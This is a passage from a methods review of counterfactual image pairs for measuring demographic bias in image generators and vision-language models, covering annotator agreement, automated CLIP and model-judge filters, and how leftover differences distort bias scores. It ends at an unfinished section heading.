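Two annotators can agree completely and both be wrong. Suppose 10 of 200 pairs have a changed expression and another 20 have a changed background. Ana and Ben both look only at the faces, so they fail the same 10 pairs and pass the other 190. Their kappa is 1, although they have missed 20 of the 30 bad pairs.

Anything that gives annotators the same expectations can have this effect. The two annotators in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* knew the study's hypothesis, which could have influenced them in the same direction. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, the researchers first labeled a small set of images themselves and excluded crowdworkers who agreed with them less than 70% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but it also favors annotators who share the researchers' interpretation. Agreement among the remaining workers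 is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation is right.

Roy and colleagues' results show that higher agreement can accompany lower accuracy. Their annotators agreed more about objects than about social groups, with average weighted kappas of 0.691 and 0.648. But the majority chose the image that the researchers considered correct in 82% of the object examples, compared with 86% of the examples involving social groups.

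Testing an annotator's accuracy requires some items with known answers. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), a study of demographic bias in generated pictures of objects, one annotator checked 1,040 labels assigned by software. About 5% of the items in the check had deliberately wrong labels, and the annotator caught all the clearly distinguishable ones. A single annotator can't produce a kappa, but this result is evidence of accuracy, which a kappa would not have provided.

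A researcher could take counterfactual pairs that differ only in the face and alter the background of one image in some of the pairs. The unaltered pairs would show how often annotators report a change that isn't there. The planted changes should be about as subtle as the errors the pair generator makes, because an annotator who notices a missing wall might still miss a different countertop. The number of planted pairs also matters, since even if an annotator catches all of 50 planted changes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

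### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of labels. For two annotators and two labels, it has only four numbers, and readers can use it to calculate kappa, AC1 and agreement on failures, and to see whether one annotator was stricter. With more annotators, a researcher can publish the anonymised individual labels and a kappa for each pair of annotators, as Roy and colleagues did.

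Papers should report kappa separately for each attribute. Averaging the kappas for gender, eyeglasses and race in *EquiSteer*, for example, would give about 0.89 and hide the much lower agreement about race. In a check of counterfactual pairs, a high kappa for "gender changed" could similarly hide a low one for "expression stayed the same". Papers should also report the name of the statistic, any weights, and the share of pairs that failed alongside each value.

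Readers also need to know which pairs the annotators saw. A sentence such as "Two annotators checked 200 pairs chosen at random after automated filtering" is enough to explain why kappa might be 0.37 when raw agreement is 94%. If the sample included extra rejected pairs, the researcher should state how many. A kappa between a person and a model belongs in a separate row because it doesn't measure agreement between human annotators.

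A confidence interval for kappa is especially important when failures are rare. The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable when there are only a few disagreements, and it assumes that the pairs are independent. A better method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the labeled data with replacement, recalculates kappa for each one, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several pairs come from the same counterfactual set, the bootstrap should draw whole sets, because pairs from the same set often share an error.

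Finally, the researcher should explain how disagreements were resolved and calculate kappa from the labels as they stood beforehand. In Panda and colleagues' study, the two annotators settled 15 disputed responses by discussion. Discussion allows annotators to correct oversights, but a more confident annotator may also persuade the other. Mousi and colleagues gave disputed items to a third annotator. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, the researchers reviewed every image that either annotator had marked as a failure.

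That last rule catches most errors if the annotators overlook different things. If each independently catches 90% of the bad pairs, together they will catch 99%. But the rule can also create a lot of work. If 5% of pairs are bad and each annotator wrongly fails 10% of the good ones, the researchers will have to review about 23% of the dataset. They will still miss any bad pair that both annotators passed.

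The choice of exclusion rule can change the dataset considerably without changing kappa. In Ana and Ben's filtered sample, where kappa is 0.37, removing only the pairs that both annotators failed would exclude 4 of the 200, while removing every pair that either failed would exclude 16.

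## Human judgements when the tested model makes the pair

Suppose a researcher prompts an image generator for a man working as a chef and then for a woman working as a chef, and it shows the man cooking and the woman smiling at the camera. If the researcher gives these pictures to a vision-language model and asks who earns more, the pair cannot isolate the effect of gender, because the model might be responding to the cooking. But if the generator is the model being tested, the pair is valid. Only the gender changed in the prompt, so the difference in activity shows how the generator depicts men and women.

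When the tested model makes the pair, annotators describe what changed and by how much, rather than deciding whether the pair is good enough to use. The researcher keeps every pair. If an annotator wrongly reports that the model lightened someone's skin, the error becomes part of the measured bias, whereas wrongly rejecting a pair from a bias probe loses the researcher one pair.

### Instructions that do not ask for the change

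A change of gender or race counts as a finding only if it was not requested in the prompt. BiasPainter, an early test of this kind, therefore includes a human check of the prompts. *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) started with 54 photographs of people of three races, two genders and three age groups. Six image models then edited each photograph with 228 prompts, such as "a person who is a lawyer" or "a person with a book".

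Ten annotators rated how relevant each word was to race, gender or age from 1 to 5. To remove words like "actress", Wang and colleagues dropped those with an average above 3. This cutoff is lenient, since a word rated in the middle of the scale could stay.

Software then compared each edited image with its original. A commercial service estimated gender and age, and the average pixel value of the facial skin served as a proxy for race. In a human evaluation, this automatic detection was 90.8% accurate. But skin tone is a crude proxy for race, because an editor that moves someone into a dim room also darkens their skin in the image.

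In a supplementary experiment, Seo and colleagues adapted 50 sentences about occupations from WinoBias, a benchmark for gender bias in how language models interpret pronouns, and gave them to two image editors with portraits of men and women. The editors followed the occupational stereotype in 84% and 86% of cases. But most of the sentences meant to test male stereotypes contain "he", as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases", and the sentences for female stereotypes use "she". An editor that turns the lawyer into a man may only be following the instruction. Because the prompts are not neutral, these percentages are weak evidence of stereotyping.

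### Ratings of edited portraits

The main experiment is better designed. In *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (2026), a version of the portrait study already described, Seo and colleagues used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Three editors applied 20 prompts to each portrait, producing 5,040 images. Half of the prompts concern occupations, and half concern aging, disability or hardship. The prompts refer to "the person" or "the individual" and avoid pronouns. One prompt still hints at gender by placing the person in an area reserved for pregnancy and implying that they need to be there.

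Seo and colleagues define stereotype replacement as adding stereotypical demographic attributes that the prompt did not specify. However, their scores cover any change in skin tone, race, gender or age, whether or not it fits a stereotype about the role.

Two vision-language models scored all 5,040 images. By their scores, 72 to 75% of the edits of Indian and Black people lightened the skin, compared with 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because very light skin has little room to become lighter. But the scale doesn't explain why changes of apparent race also differed greatly between groups. The next table shows how often each editor changed apparent race, by the race of the person in the source portrait.

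| Editor | Indian | Middle Eastern | Black | Latino | Southeast Asian | East Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 18.5% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Step1X-Edit | 10.2% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 11.8% | 10.4% | 9.7% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 3.2% |

The paper's main text gives overall rates of 14% for Indian people, 6% for East Asian people and 1% for white people. The last two are slightly lower than the averages of the figures in the table.

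Step1X-Edit changed race least often overall, but it also had the most soft erasure, with the edit missing or only weakly applied in 21.6% of images. When a model barely edits an image, it has little opportunity to change anything else. Qwen-Image-Edit did better, with soft erasure in only 3.0% of images and a race change in 9.2%.

### What the 30 annotators confirmed

Seo and colleagues then recruited 30 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to rate 1,000 edited images. Half of these came from the main experiment. For the other half, the editors had received an additional instruction to preserve the person's features. Three people rated each image. They saw the original portrait beside two edited versions and answered five questions for each version, on scales from 1 to 5:

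1. Was the edit successfully applied?
2. Did the skin tone change unintentionally?
3. Did the person's race appear to change?
4. Did the person's gender appear to change?
5. Did the person's age appear to change?

The human ratings confirmed one racial difference, which was in skin tone. Skin tone scores varied with the race of the person in the source portrait (p < 0.001) and differed between white people and everyone else (p = 0.02). Seo and colleagues report no such test of the human scores for race change, so the figures in the table depend on the two models' judgments.

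Even the skin tone result is less certain than the p-values suggest. If the first test used the 500 images from the main experiment, race explains only about 5% of the variation in the ranked scores. Those images also come from only 84 people, 12 of each race, so many of the faces appear more than once. A standard test treats the images as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

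Another problem is that the second question has two conflicting scales. The scoring guide for skin tone runs from 1 ("much darker") to 5 ("much lighter"), with 3 for no change, but the question as listed for the annotators runs from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes, significantly"). Someone who saw no change should answer 3 on the first scale and 1 on the second. The average human scores for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, which could mean that skin became very slightly lighter or that it changed noticeably in an unknown direction. If annotators saw only the no-to-yes scale, their answers can't confirm that skin became lighter.

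Agreement between raters was low. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.28 across questions, and Krippendorff's alpha from 0.23 to 0.46. Alpha was probably higher because the version used treats neighboring scores as only a small disagreement. The prevalence effect may have lowered both measures for race and gender, because most portraits kept both. No value is given for each question, so readers can't tell which ratings were least consistent.

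Averaging three ratings helps. If alpha is taken as the reliability *r* of one annotator, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of three is

3*r* / (1 + 2*r*)

This gives about 0.47 for the least reliable question and 0.72 for the most reliable. Such scores can reveal a difference between groups of about 70 images each, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether an editor changed a particular person's race.

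The study design could also have influenced the answers. The consent form stated that the study was about bias in AI image edits, and the interface showed demographic information next to the source portrait. The expected time of 25 to 30 minutes for 100 images allowed three to four seconds per answer. Seventeen of the 30 participants were white, eight were Black and only one was Asian, although three of the seven groups in the portraits were East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian. If the other-race effect applies to this task, the panel may have missed more changes in those faces.

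The additional instruction listed visible features of the person, such as skin tone, face shape and hair, and told the editor to preserve them. It made a small difference. On average, it lowered human scores for race change by 0.14 points and for gender change by 0.17, but it also lowered edit success by 0.43. Researchers who use similar wording to make counterfactual pairs should therefore check whether the target attribute still changes.

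The instruction reduced race change in FLUX.2-dev by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people, according to the models' scores. The reductions average 0.87 points across the seven races. This is hard to reconcile with the average score without the instruction, which was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1 and so could have fallen by at most 0.62. The instruction may well have helped some groups more than others, but how much more is uncertain.

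### Men at work and women posing

Text-to-image generators have no source portrait, so researchers need another way to make the two images comparable. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave four generators prompts such as "A realistic photograph of a man working as" an engineer, then changed "man" to "woman" and reused the same random noise. They covered 20 occupations, with 50 pairs per occupation in the first set of images.

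They call the result "depiction bias". If φ(*x*) is a list of visual facts about image *x* that the prompt leaves open, the depiction bias for an occupation is the average difference within its pairs:

β = E[φ(*x*_woman) − φ(*x*_man)]

For instance, φ might contain a 1 if the person is performing a task and a 0 if not. A value of −0.2 for that item would mean the generator shows women performing a task 20 percentage points less often than men. Chakraborty and colleagues include pose, gaze, expression, clothing and objects in φ. They exclude hair length, facial hair and cosmetics, which they regard as part of the requested gender. An annotator with a narrower definition of gender would also count a difference in hair length.

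All four generators showed women working less often than men and posing more often. Men had more tools of the job, such as a hose or a gavel, and more watches and glasses. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. The differences in activity and head position did not appear in portraits with no occupation in the prompt, so they come from the combination of gender and job.

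Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash described the images under instructions not to mention gender, which reduces the risk that it would describe a woman differently because of a stereotype. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same questions about 800 images. Their answers agreed closely on whether the person looked at the camera (kappa 0.92) and less closely on whether the person was performing a task (0.65). The gap between men and women performing a task was 6 percentage points in Gemini's answers and 19 in Claude's. The direction of this bias is more certain than its size, which human annotators with a written definition of "performing a task" could help determine.

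The study is also useful to researchers who make pairs for other tests. Most of the difference in layout between the images of the man and the woman appeared in roughly the first 10 to 25% of the generation steps. If the generator followed the prompt for one gender in the early steps and then switched to the prompt for the other, the second image kept much of the first one's layout. But in three of the four generators, only 50 to 81% of the images made this way showed the requested gender.

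Chakraborty and colleagues instead averaged the model's predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps, then used only the requested prompt. This reduced their overall measure of differences in pose, gaze, activity, framing and objects by 79 to 97%, and at least 95% of the images still showed the requested gender.

These pairs would still need checking before use in a bias probe. In one generator, FLUX.1, the share of pairs in which only the woman smiled exceeded the share in which only the man smiled by 34.4 percentage points. Averaging reduced this to 19.7 points, which is still a strong confound. The age gap shrank by only 29 to 40%. Editing a finished image of a man into a woman removed nearly all differences in pose and activity, but that comparison did not cover expression or age.

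### Objects without people

The prompts in *When Cars Have Stereotypes* mention a demographic group but ask for images without people, such as "car for women, one product only, no people". Five generators made 20 images for each prompt. Annotators can't judge whether a person stayed the same across these images. They can only describe the objects, and the researchers then compare the descriptions for different groups. The difference score for body type between cars for men and cars for women reached its maximum of 1, with mostly sedans for men and compact cars or hatchbacks for women.

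A single annotator checked 1,040 of the vision-language model's labels and considered 960 (92.3%) correct. Most of the disputed labels involved subjective boundaries or unclear attributes. The annotator was one of the study's authors but had not worked on the labeling method or the framework. This is better than having the designers check their own work, but an author still has a stake in the result.

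Accurate labels also don't determine which results count as bias. The researchers report that all 20 images shared the same value in 852 cases, or 26.6%. That percentage implies 3,200 cases in total, which matches the number of combinations of five generators, eight objects, ten prompts and eight attributes. Because the attributes include whether the product or background contains text, the 26.6% can include unremarkable results, such as 20 laptops without text, as well as stereotyped ones, such as 20 rose gold laptops for women. Annotators could make the figure more informative by marking which uniform results reflect a stereotype.

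### Editors that change some groups more than others

The largest of these studies examined ordinary edits to faces, such as a new hair color or a hat. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, applied sequences of four edits to 1,066 celebrity photographs and evaluated about a million images from six editing models. An "overedit" is a change that nobody requested, such as stubble appearing when the instruction was to make the hair red. The next table gives the number of overedits per 100 instructions in the tests of hair and facial hair. The first two columns of numbers come from one collection of photographs and the last two from another, which has labels for skin tone.

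| Editor | Men | Women | Dark-skinned men | Next-highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 18.0 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 15.3 (dark-skinned women) |
| Bagel-Edit | 23.5 | 14.4 | 38.7 | 23.2 (light-skinned women) |
| Kontext-Pro | 25.5 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 20.9 (dark-skinned women) |
| Qwen-Edit | 30.4 | 20.4 | 49.9 | 28.5 (light-skinned women) |
| Flux-Dev | 85.0 | 51.6 | 106.7 | 76.9 (light-skinned men) |
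| SeedEdit 3.0 | – | – | 33.3 | 17.0 (light-skinned men) |

The pattern extends beyond hair. Across four kinds of tests and six editors, dark-skinned men had the most overedits in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Nano Banana on hats and glasses, where dark-skinned women had the most. Older people usually had more overedits than younger people. Most editors carried out the requested edits about equally well for each gender and skin tone, so checking only whether the edits succeeded would have missed most of these differences.

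Some of the gap between men and women may arise because two of the eight attributes Nair and colleagues tracked were mustaches and beards, which give an editor more to change on a man's face. This can't explain why dark-skinned men had more overedits than light-skinned men. Hairstyles might explain part of that difference, because an editor asked to recolor the hair of a man with a shaved head has to generate a hairstyle too. The skin tone comparison includes only 16 dark-skinned men, so a few people's hairstyles could affect the result.

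Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, counted these overedits by labeling the attributes before and after each edit. Four annotators labeled 300 images to test it, and the model matched the majority of them on 79.65% of the labels. It must often have repeated the same mistakes from one image to the next, because random mistakes at that rate would have produced at least two false overedits per instruction, and the study found about 0.25 overedits per instruction in total. But if the labels were less consistent for dark-skinned men, the model would have counted more false changes for them. The test images included three people from each combination of gender and skin tone, which is too few to rule this out.

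Nair and colleagues did not ask the editors to change race or gender, so their rates do not apply directly to counterfactual pairs. Still, their results and those of Seo and colleagues make it unsafe to assume that editing errors are random. So do the human checks by Jung and colleagues and by Howard and colleagues, in which failures were more common for some groups than for others.

Suppose a researcher edits 100 photographs of men into women and 100 photographs of women into men. The editor adds a smile to 30% of the men's photographs and 18% of the women's, so in the finished pairs, 30 of the women and 18 of the men have an added smile. The difference is 12 out of 200 pairs, or 6 percentage points, and it stays about the same however many pairs the researcher makes. If the two rates were equal, the added smiles would cancel out on average. If the researcher had started only with men, the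 difference would be 30 points.

Starting with people from every group therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Another option is to edit both images in a pair from the same source, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten versions of each photograph. Stray changes that the editor makes regardless of the target attribute will then affect both images, but changes that depend on the attribute will still differ between them. If the editor tends to lighten dark skin, for example, the Black and white versions will look more alike than intended, and the tested model may appear less biased than it is.

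Annotators' ratings can reveal these patterns if the researcher records the source group and the direction of each edit. A skin tone scale with "no change" clearly marked in the middle would show whether errors skew toward lighter skin. The researcher should compare average ratings between source groups before removing any pairs, because the rejected pairs contain much of the evidence that the editor treats groups differently.

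## Automated checks compared with human judgement

Howard and colleagues generated 5.4 million images for SocialCounterfactuals, too many for people to filter, so they used software for most of the filtering. A program can compare every pixel in a pair and apply the same rule to every pair. However, it usually measures a proxy for what the researcher wants to know, such as a similarity score instead of whether the background stayed the same.

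### The checks behind FOCUS

Chen and colleagues call their set of 480 edited photographs FOCUS, and every check they describe on these images is automated.

A program located the face and measured how much the pixels differed between images from the same photograph. The mean difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. This is good evidence that the editor mostly changed the face, but weak evidence that the other changes don't matter. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a mean of 0.022 could come from a barely visible change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255 throughout the area outside the face, or from a complete change in a small part of it. A stethoscope that covers 1% of that area and changes its pixels by an average of 0.5 would add only 0.005 to the mean.

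A small pixel difference outside the face can be a sign of a bad edit. If the editor darkens a person's face but leaves the neck and hands pale, the pair will score well but look wrong to anyone. The difference within the face is ambiguous too, because a new expression also changes pixels. The measurement is most useful for choosing which pairs people should inspect first, starting with those that changed most outside the face.

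Second, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the race and gender of the people in a subset of the images. It matched the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time. Clothing and setting are meant to be the same in all ten versions, so GPT-4o probably recognised the target attributes from the edited features. Chen and colleagues do not give the size of the subset. One error in 48 images would produce the same percentage, and the true error rate could then be as high as about 11%. A caricature would also pass this check, since exaggerated features make a face easier to classify.

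Third, the researchers asked a vision-language model, in two different wordings, whether each expression was smiling, neutral or serious. The two answers differed for 5.0% of the images, which the researchers marked as uncertain. They counted an image as "drifted" if its label differed from the most common label among the ten edited versions of the same photograph, and 12.1% of images did. If the editor had removed the smile from all ten versions, none would have counted as drifted. The rate therefore can't show whether the editor preserved the original expression, although this is acceptable when a bias probe compares only the edited versions.

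At least half of the photographs had no drifted versions, so the rest averaged at least two each. The drift rate for each group would be more useful, because the overall rate can't show whether the changed expressions are a confound. The labels could also be biased, because a model that tends to label Black men as serious might report a new expression when only race had changed.

### Filters based on CLIP

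CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The first filter for SocialCounterfactuals required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.2 between each image and its caption, and between the images in a set. It reduced 312,000 candidate sets to 21,359. The requirement for similarity between images was very lenient. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo et al., 2024) reports an average CLIP similarity of 0.43 among ordinary photographs of men and 0.50 among those of women. Scores may differ between versions of CLIP, but pictures of two unrelated men would probably have passed. The caption requirement therefore probably did most of the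 filtering, and it does not test whether the background stayed the same.

A second filter removed about 1% of the sets for unsuitable content. The third tested whether CLIP could recognize the target attributes. For gender, CLIP compared each image with the texts "a male person" and "a female person" and chose the closer match. Howard and colleagues had labeled 100 sets of each type by hand, and they set the cutoffs so that the software's decisions would closely match their own. The table gives the number of images in which CLIP had to recognize each attribute for a set to be kept.

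| Target attributes | Images per set | Gender | Race | Physical characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 12 | 9 | – |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 10 | – | 5 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | – | 13 | 8 |

The last cutoff is surprisingly low. With five physical characteristics to choose from, random guessing would get 6 of 30 images right on average and at least 8 right about 24% of the time. Because Howard and colleagues matched the cutoffs to human decisions, this low one probably means CLIP often missed characteristics that people recognized.

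An automated check can also rely on a confound to recognize an attribute. Sirotkin and colleagues show one image from SocialCounterfactuals in which "tattoo" produced a shirtless man and another in which "old" produced a black-and-white photograph. A filter that keeps images CLIP recognizes as "old" may even be more likely to keep the black-and-white photograph. None of the filters detected the change of sport among the football players.

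Thoughtworks, the technology company that hosts Cultural Counterfactuals, describes higher similarity thresholds for that dataset. The researchers discarded any finished image whose CLIP similarity to its two source images was below 0.75 for the place or 0.85 for the person. A program then removed the person from each remaining image, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to identify the religion, country or income level from the background alone. Removing the person was sensible because the model might otherwise have guessed the religion from the person's apparent race.

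When an image failed, the researchers tried again up to 25 times, then repeated the process with other photographs of places. This saved more than 98% of the data, but it also gave bad images more chances to pass. Suppose the editor can't produce a valid image for a certain person and place, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad images. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. People should therefore look especially closely at images that needed many attempts.

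### When the checker resembles the tested model

CLIP filtered SocialCounterfactuals and was also one of the six models Howard and colleagues tested with it. The models tested on Cultural Counterfactuals include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller version of the model that checked the backgrounds. This overlap makes the tests partly circular, because the checker discards images it misreads and a related model would probably have misread many of the same ones. The test therefore loses some of the images that would have exposed that model's errors.

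Sirotkin and colleagues' results may show this effect. They measured how often one version of CLIP recognized a person's gender in three collections of images.

| Images | Men | Women | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.4% | 92.8% | 14.4 |
| Photographs edited by Sirotkin and colleagues | 92.3% | 97.2% | 5.0 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

They conclude that SocialCounterfactuals greatly underestimates the model's bias. The filter probably explains part of the difference. Sets that varied gender stayed in SocialCounterfactuals only if CLIP recognized the gender in every image, so another version of CLIP was likely to do well on them. The real photographs are also an imperfect standard, because they may show men and women in different settings.

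Howard and colleagues' main results come from images that had passed only the first filter, but that filter could also have affected the results. If CLIP strongly associates an occupation with men, pictures of women in that occupation may match their captions poorly, and the filter will discard the whole set. It would then remove the occupations for which CLIP is most biased. The bias scores alone are not evidence of this effect, because CLIP had one of the two lowest scores but the other belonged to FLAVA, which was not used for filtering.

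Howard and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have introduced bias. They argue that this effect is small compared with the benefit, because training other models on the dataset reduced those models' bias, even when measured on real photographs. This is a good reason to use the images for training, but it does not show that the images measure bias accurately.

The automated check in Cultural Counterfactuals may have biased its comparison between models. Thoughtworks lists Qwen2.5-VL among the models with more cultural awareness, but a larger Qwen model had selected backgrounds it could recognize, which may have given the smaller Qwen2.5-VL an advantage. Researchers could test this by having people label a sample of the discarded images, restoring the valid ones and repeating the comparison. A checker from another developer would reduce the problem but might not remove it, because different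 companies' models learn from similar web images.

### Realistic images can still make bad pairs

Sirotkin and colleagues' 2024 method replaced only the visible skin of people in photographs, leaving clothing and background unchanged. They compared the results with older synthetic images on several measures of realism, three of which appear below.

| Images | Human Preference Score | Aesthetic Score | FID |
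|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.12 | 3.76 | – |
| Photographs edited by Sirotkin and colleagues | 0.11 | 3.61 | 17.0 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 0.16 | 4.49 | 54.9 |

The first two scores come from models trained on people's assessments of synthetic images, and higher is better. Both rate SocialCounterfactuals as more "realistic" than real photographs. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that these models give too much weight to local details. The models may instead measure how attractive an image is, in which case a polished synthetic portrait could easily score higher than a snapshot.

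Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a collection of images differs statistically from a collection of real ones, so a lower score is better. This comparison favored the edited photographs because they kept most of the pixels from the real ones. FID also does not measure how images are paired, and the more convincing images from newer generators do not solve this problem. A collection that paired random photographs of men with random photographs of women could have an excellent FID and still be useless as counterfactual pairs.

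### Model judges and people

Researchers can give a vision-language model the same questions as human annotators instead of calculating a similarity score. Seo and colleagues did this in their study of portrait editors, so the model's scores can be compared directly with the annotators' on 500 edited images. The scores below run from 1 to 5.

| Editor | Edit success, models | Edit success, people | Race change, models | Race change, people |
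|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 1.42 | 1.45 |

The models gave every editor a higher score for edit success than people did, so they probably missed some failed edits. They also ranked FLUX.2-dev slightly above Qwen-Image-Edit, while people clearly preferred Qwen-Image-Edit. A researcher's choice of pair generator could therefore depend on whether models or people judged the edits.

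The averages for race change are much closer, but similar averages don't mean that the models and people flagged the same portraits as changed. If the models flagged 50 portraits and people flagged 50 different ones, the averages could be identical. Deciding which pairs to discard requires agreement on individual images, which this table can't show.

The model scores combine the answers of Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini. When the two scores differed by no more than one point, Seo and colleagues averaged them. They flagged larger disagreements for human review. These made up less than 10% of cases and often arose because a change in skin tone was ambiguous or the editor had only partly applied the edit. This is a good way to direct people to difficult cases, but it misses errors that both models make. The two models usually gave similar scores, yet their combined score for Step1X-Edit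 was 0.93 points above the human one, so both probably scored it too high.

A model judge can also agree with people better on one generator's images than on another's. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can show worlds with altered natural laws, such as gravity that pulls sideways. Two people scored 1,000 images without knowing which generator had made them, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.85. Lei and colleagues then compared the average human score with the scores from two model judges.

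| Judge | Images from Nano Banana Pro | Images from FLUX.2-dev | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.835 | 0.584 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.736 | 0.754 | 0.760 |

Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other on images from Nano Banana Pro, which is also a Gemini model. It agreed with them much less on images from FLUX.2-dev. Part of this difference may come from how much the scores varied in each set, because kappa tends to rise when scores vary more. That would also explain why Qwen3-VL had a higher kappa for all the images together than for either half.

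The kappas do not show that Gemini-3-Pro favors Nano Banana Pro, a related model. When the prompt described the altered result explicitly, Gemini-3-Pro gave Nano Banana Pro an average of 0.76, compared with 0.67 from Qwen3-VL. But it also gave higher averages than Qwen3-VL to generators from other companies, with 0.74 compared with 0.66 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.73 compared with 0.63 for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0.

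In early tests, Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high scores to ordinary-looking images even though the prompt had described an altered law, so Lei and colleagues instructed it to look for flaws. A model that checks counterfactual pairs could similarly report that the clothing stayed the same because it usually does. The images Lei and colleagues tested did not involve demographic changes, so the kappas do not apply to changes of race or gender. Still, a researcher who switches to a new pair generator should compare the model judge with people again.

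### Differences that people miss

People are poor at noticing some changes, even large ones, which psychologists call change blindness. In experiments that Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark published in 1997, a photograph and an altered copy alternated on a screen with a brief blank between them. Viewers often needed many alternations to find the change, especially in a less interesting part of the scene. Without the blank, they usually found it quickly because the change drew their attention.

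An annotator who looks back and forth between two images side by side can miss small differences, and in a counterfactual pair the new face is likely to attract most of the attention. A better display would cover the face in both images and alternate them in the same position, with no blank screen in between. A pocket pen present in only one image would then blink on and off. This works only if the images line up, because even a slight shift makes everything appear to move.

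Other differences are too faint for anyone to see. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes invisible to people can be designed to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The traces that image editing leaves by accident are unlikely to be as effective, but they could become a confound if they differ between groups. Editing both images in a pair, as in FOCUS, at least prevents these traces from appearing in only one of them.

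Pixel comparisons can reveal faint differences, but not whether those differences form a pattern. To look for one, a researcher could apply Hirota and colleagues' test to the pairs by training a classifier to guess the target attribute with the person covered, and then testing it on pairs made from other photographs. If the classifier guesses gender correctly 70% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, the surroundings contain information about gender, even if annotators accepted every pair. A result near 50% is less conclusive because a better classifier might still find a pattern.

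### Dividing the work

The best division depends on whether the check requires measurement or interpretation.

| Check | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing faces, extra people and damaged files | Software, with people checking a sample | The answers are usually clear, and software can check every image |
| Brightness, color and position outside the face | Software | People overlook small changes |
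| Whether perceived race or gender changed | Both | Software can remove clear failures, but the attribute depends on how people see the face |
| Expression and apparent age | Both | Software can look for patterns in every pair, but its labels may be biased |
| Whether a difference could affect the answer to the researcher's question | People | A program may not recognize that a different sport or countertop matters |
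| Patterns across groups | Both | People can rate the images, and software can compare the ratings |

People should also check the filtering software by reviewing pairs it rejected as well as pairs it accepted. Suppose they review 200 of each and find that 10 accepted pairs are invalid and 60 rejected pairs are valid. The filter then accepts few invalid pairs, but 30% of the pairs it rejects are valid. That may not matter if the researcher can easily make more. But if most of the wrongly rejected pairs show dark-skinned women, the filter is biased, and making more pairs and putting them through the same filter will not fix the bias.

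## How much leftover differences change a measured bias

Any large set of counterfactual pairs still contains some unintended differences after people and software have checked it. Their effect on a bias score depends on how unevenly they occur between groups and how strongly the tested model responds to them.

### A smile in one pair out of ten

Suppose a researcher asks a vision-language model whether the person in each image seems competent. In 10% of the pairs, the image editor has added a smile to the woman but not to the man. If a smile raises the share of favorable answers by 30 percentage points, the measured gap between women and men will include an error of

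0.10 × 30 = 3 points

in women's favor. A model that ignores gender will appear to prefer women by 3 points, and a model that really prefers men by 3 points will appear unbiased.

Now suppose the editor adds a smile to only the woman in 10% of the pairs and to only the man in another 10%. The average error is zero, but a fifth of the pairs are still wrong by 30 points in one direction or the other. The standard deviation of the error in a single pair is

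√(0.20 × 30²) ≈ 13 points

This adds a standard error of about 1.3 points to the average gap over 100 pairs, or 0.4 points over 1,000 pairs. This error shrinks as the researcher adds pairs, unlike the 3-point error in the first example.

The errors cancel only if a smile has the same effect on the model's answers about women and men. If a smile adds 40 points for women and 20 for men, an error of 2 points remains (0.10 × 40 − 0.10 × 20). A pair where both people gain the same smile is still valid, but it measures how the model treats smiling people, which may differ from how it treats people with neutral faces.

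A researcher can estimate the effect of a smile by showing the model the same face with and without one. Even without that estimate, if 10% of the pairs have a smile in only one image, the smiles can shift the average gap by at most 10 percentage points, because a smile can change the share of favorable answers by at most 100 points.

### Expression, pose and lighting

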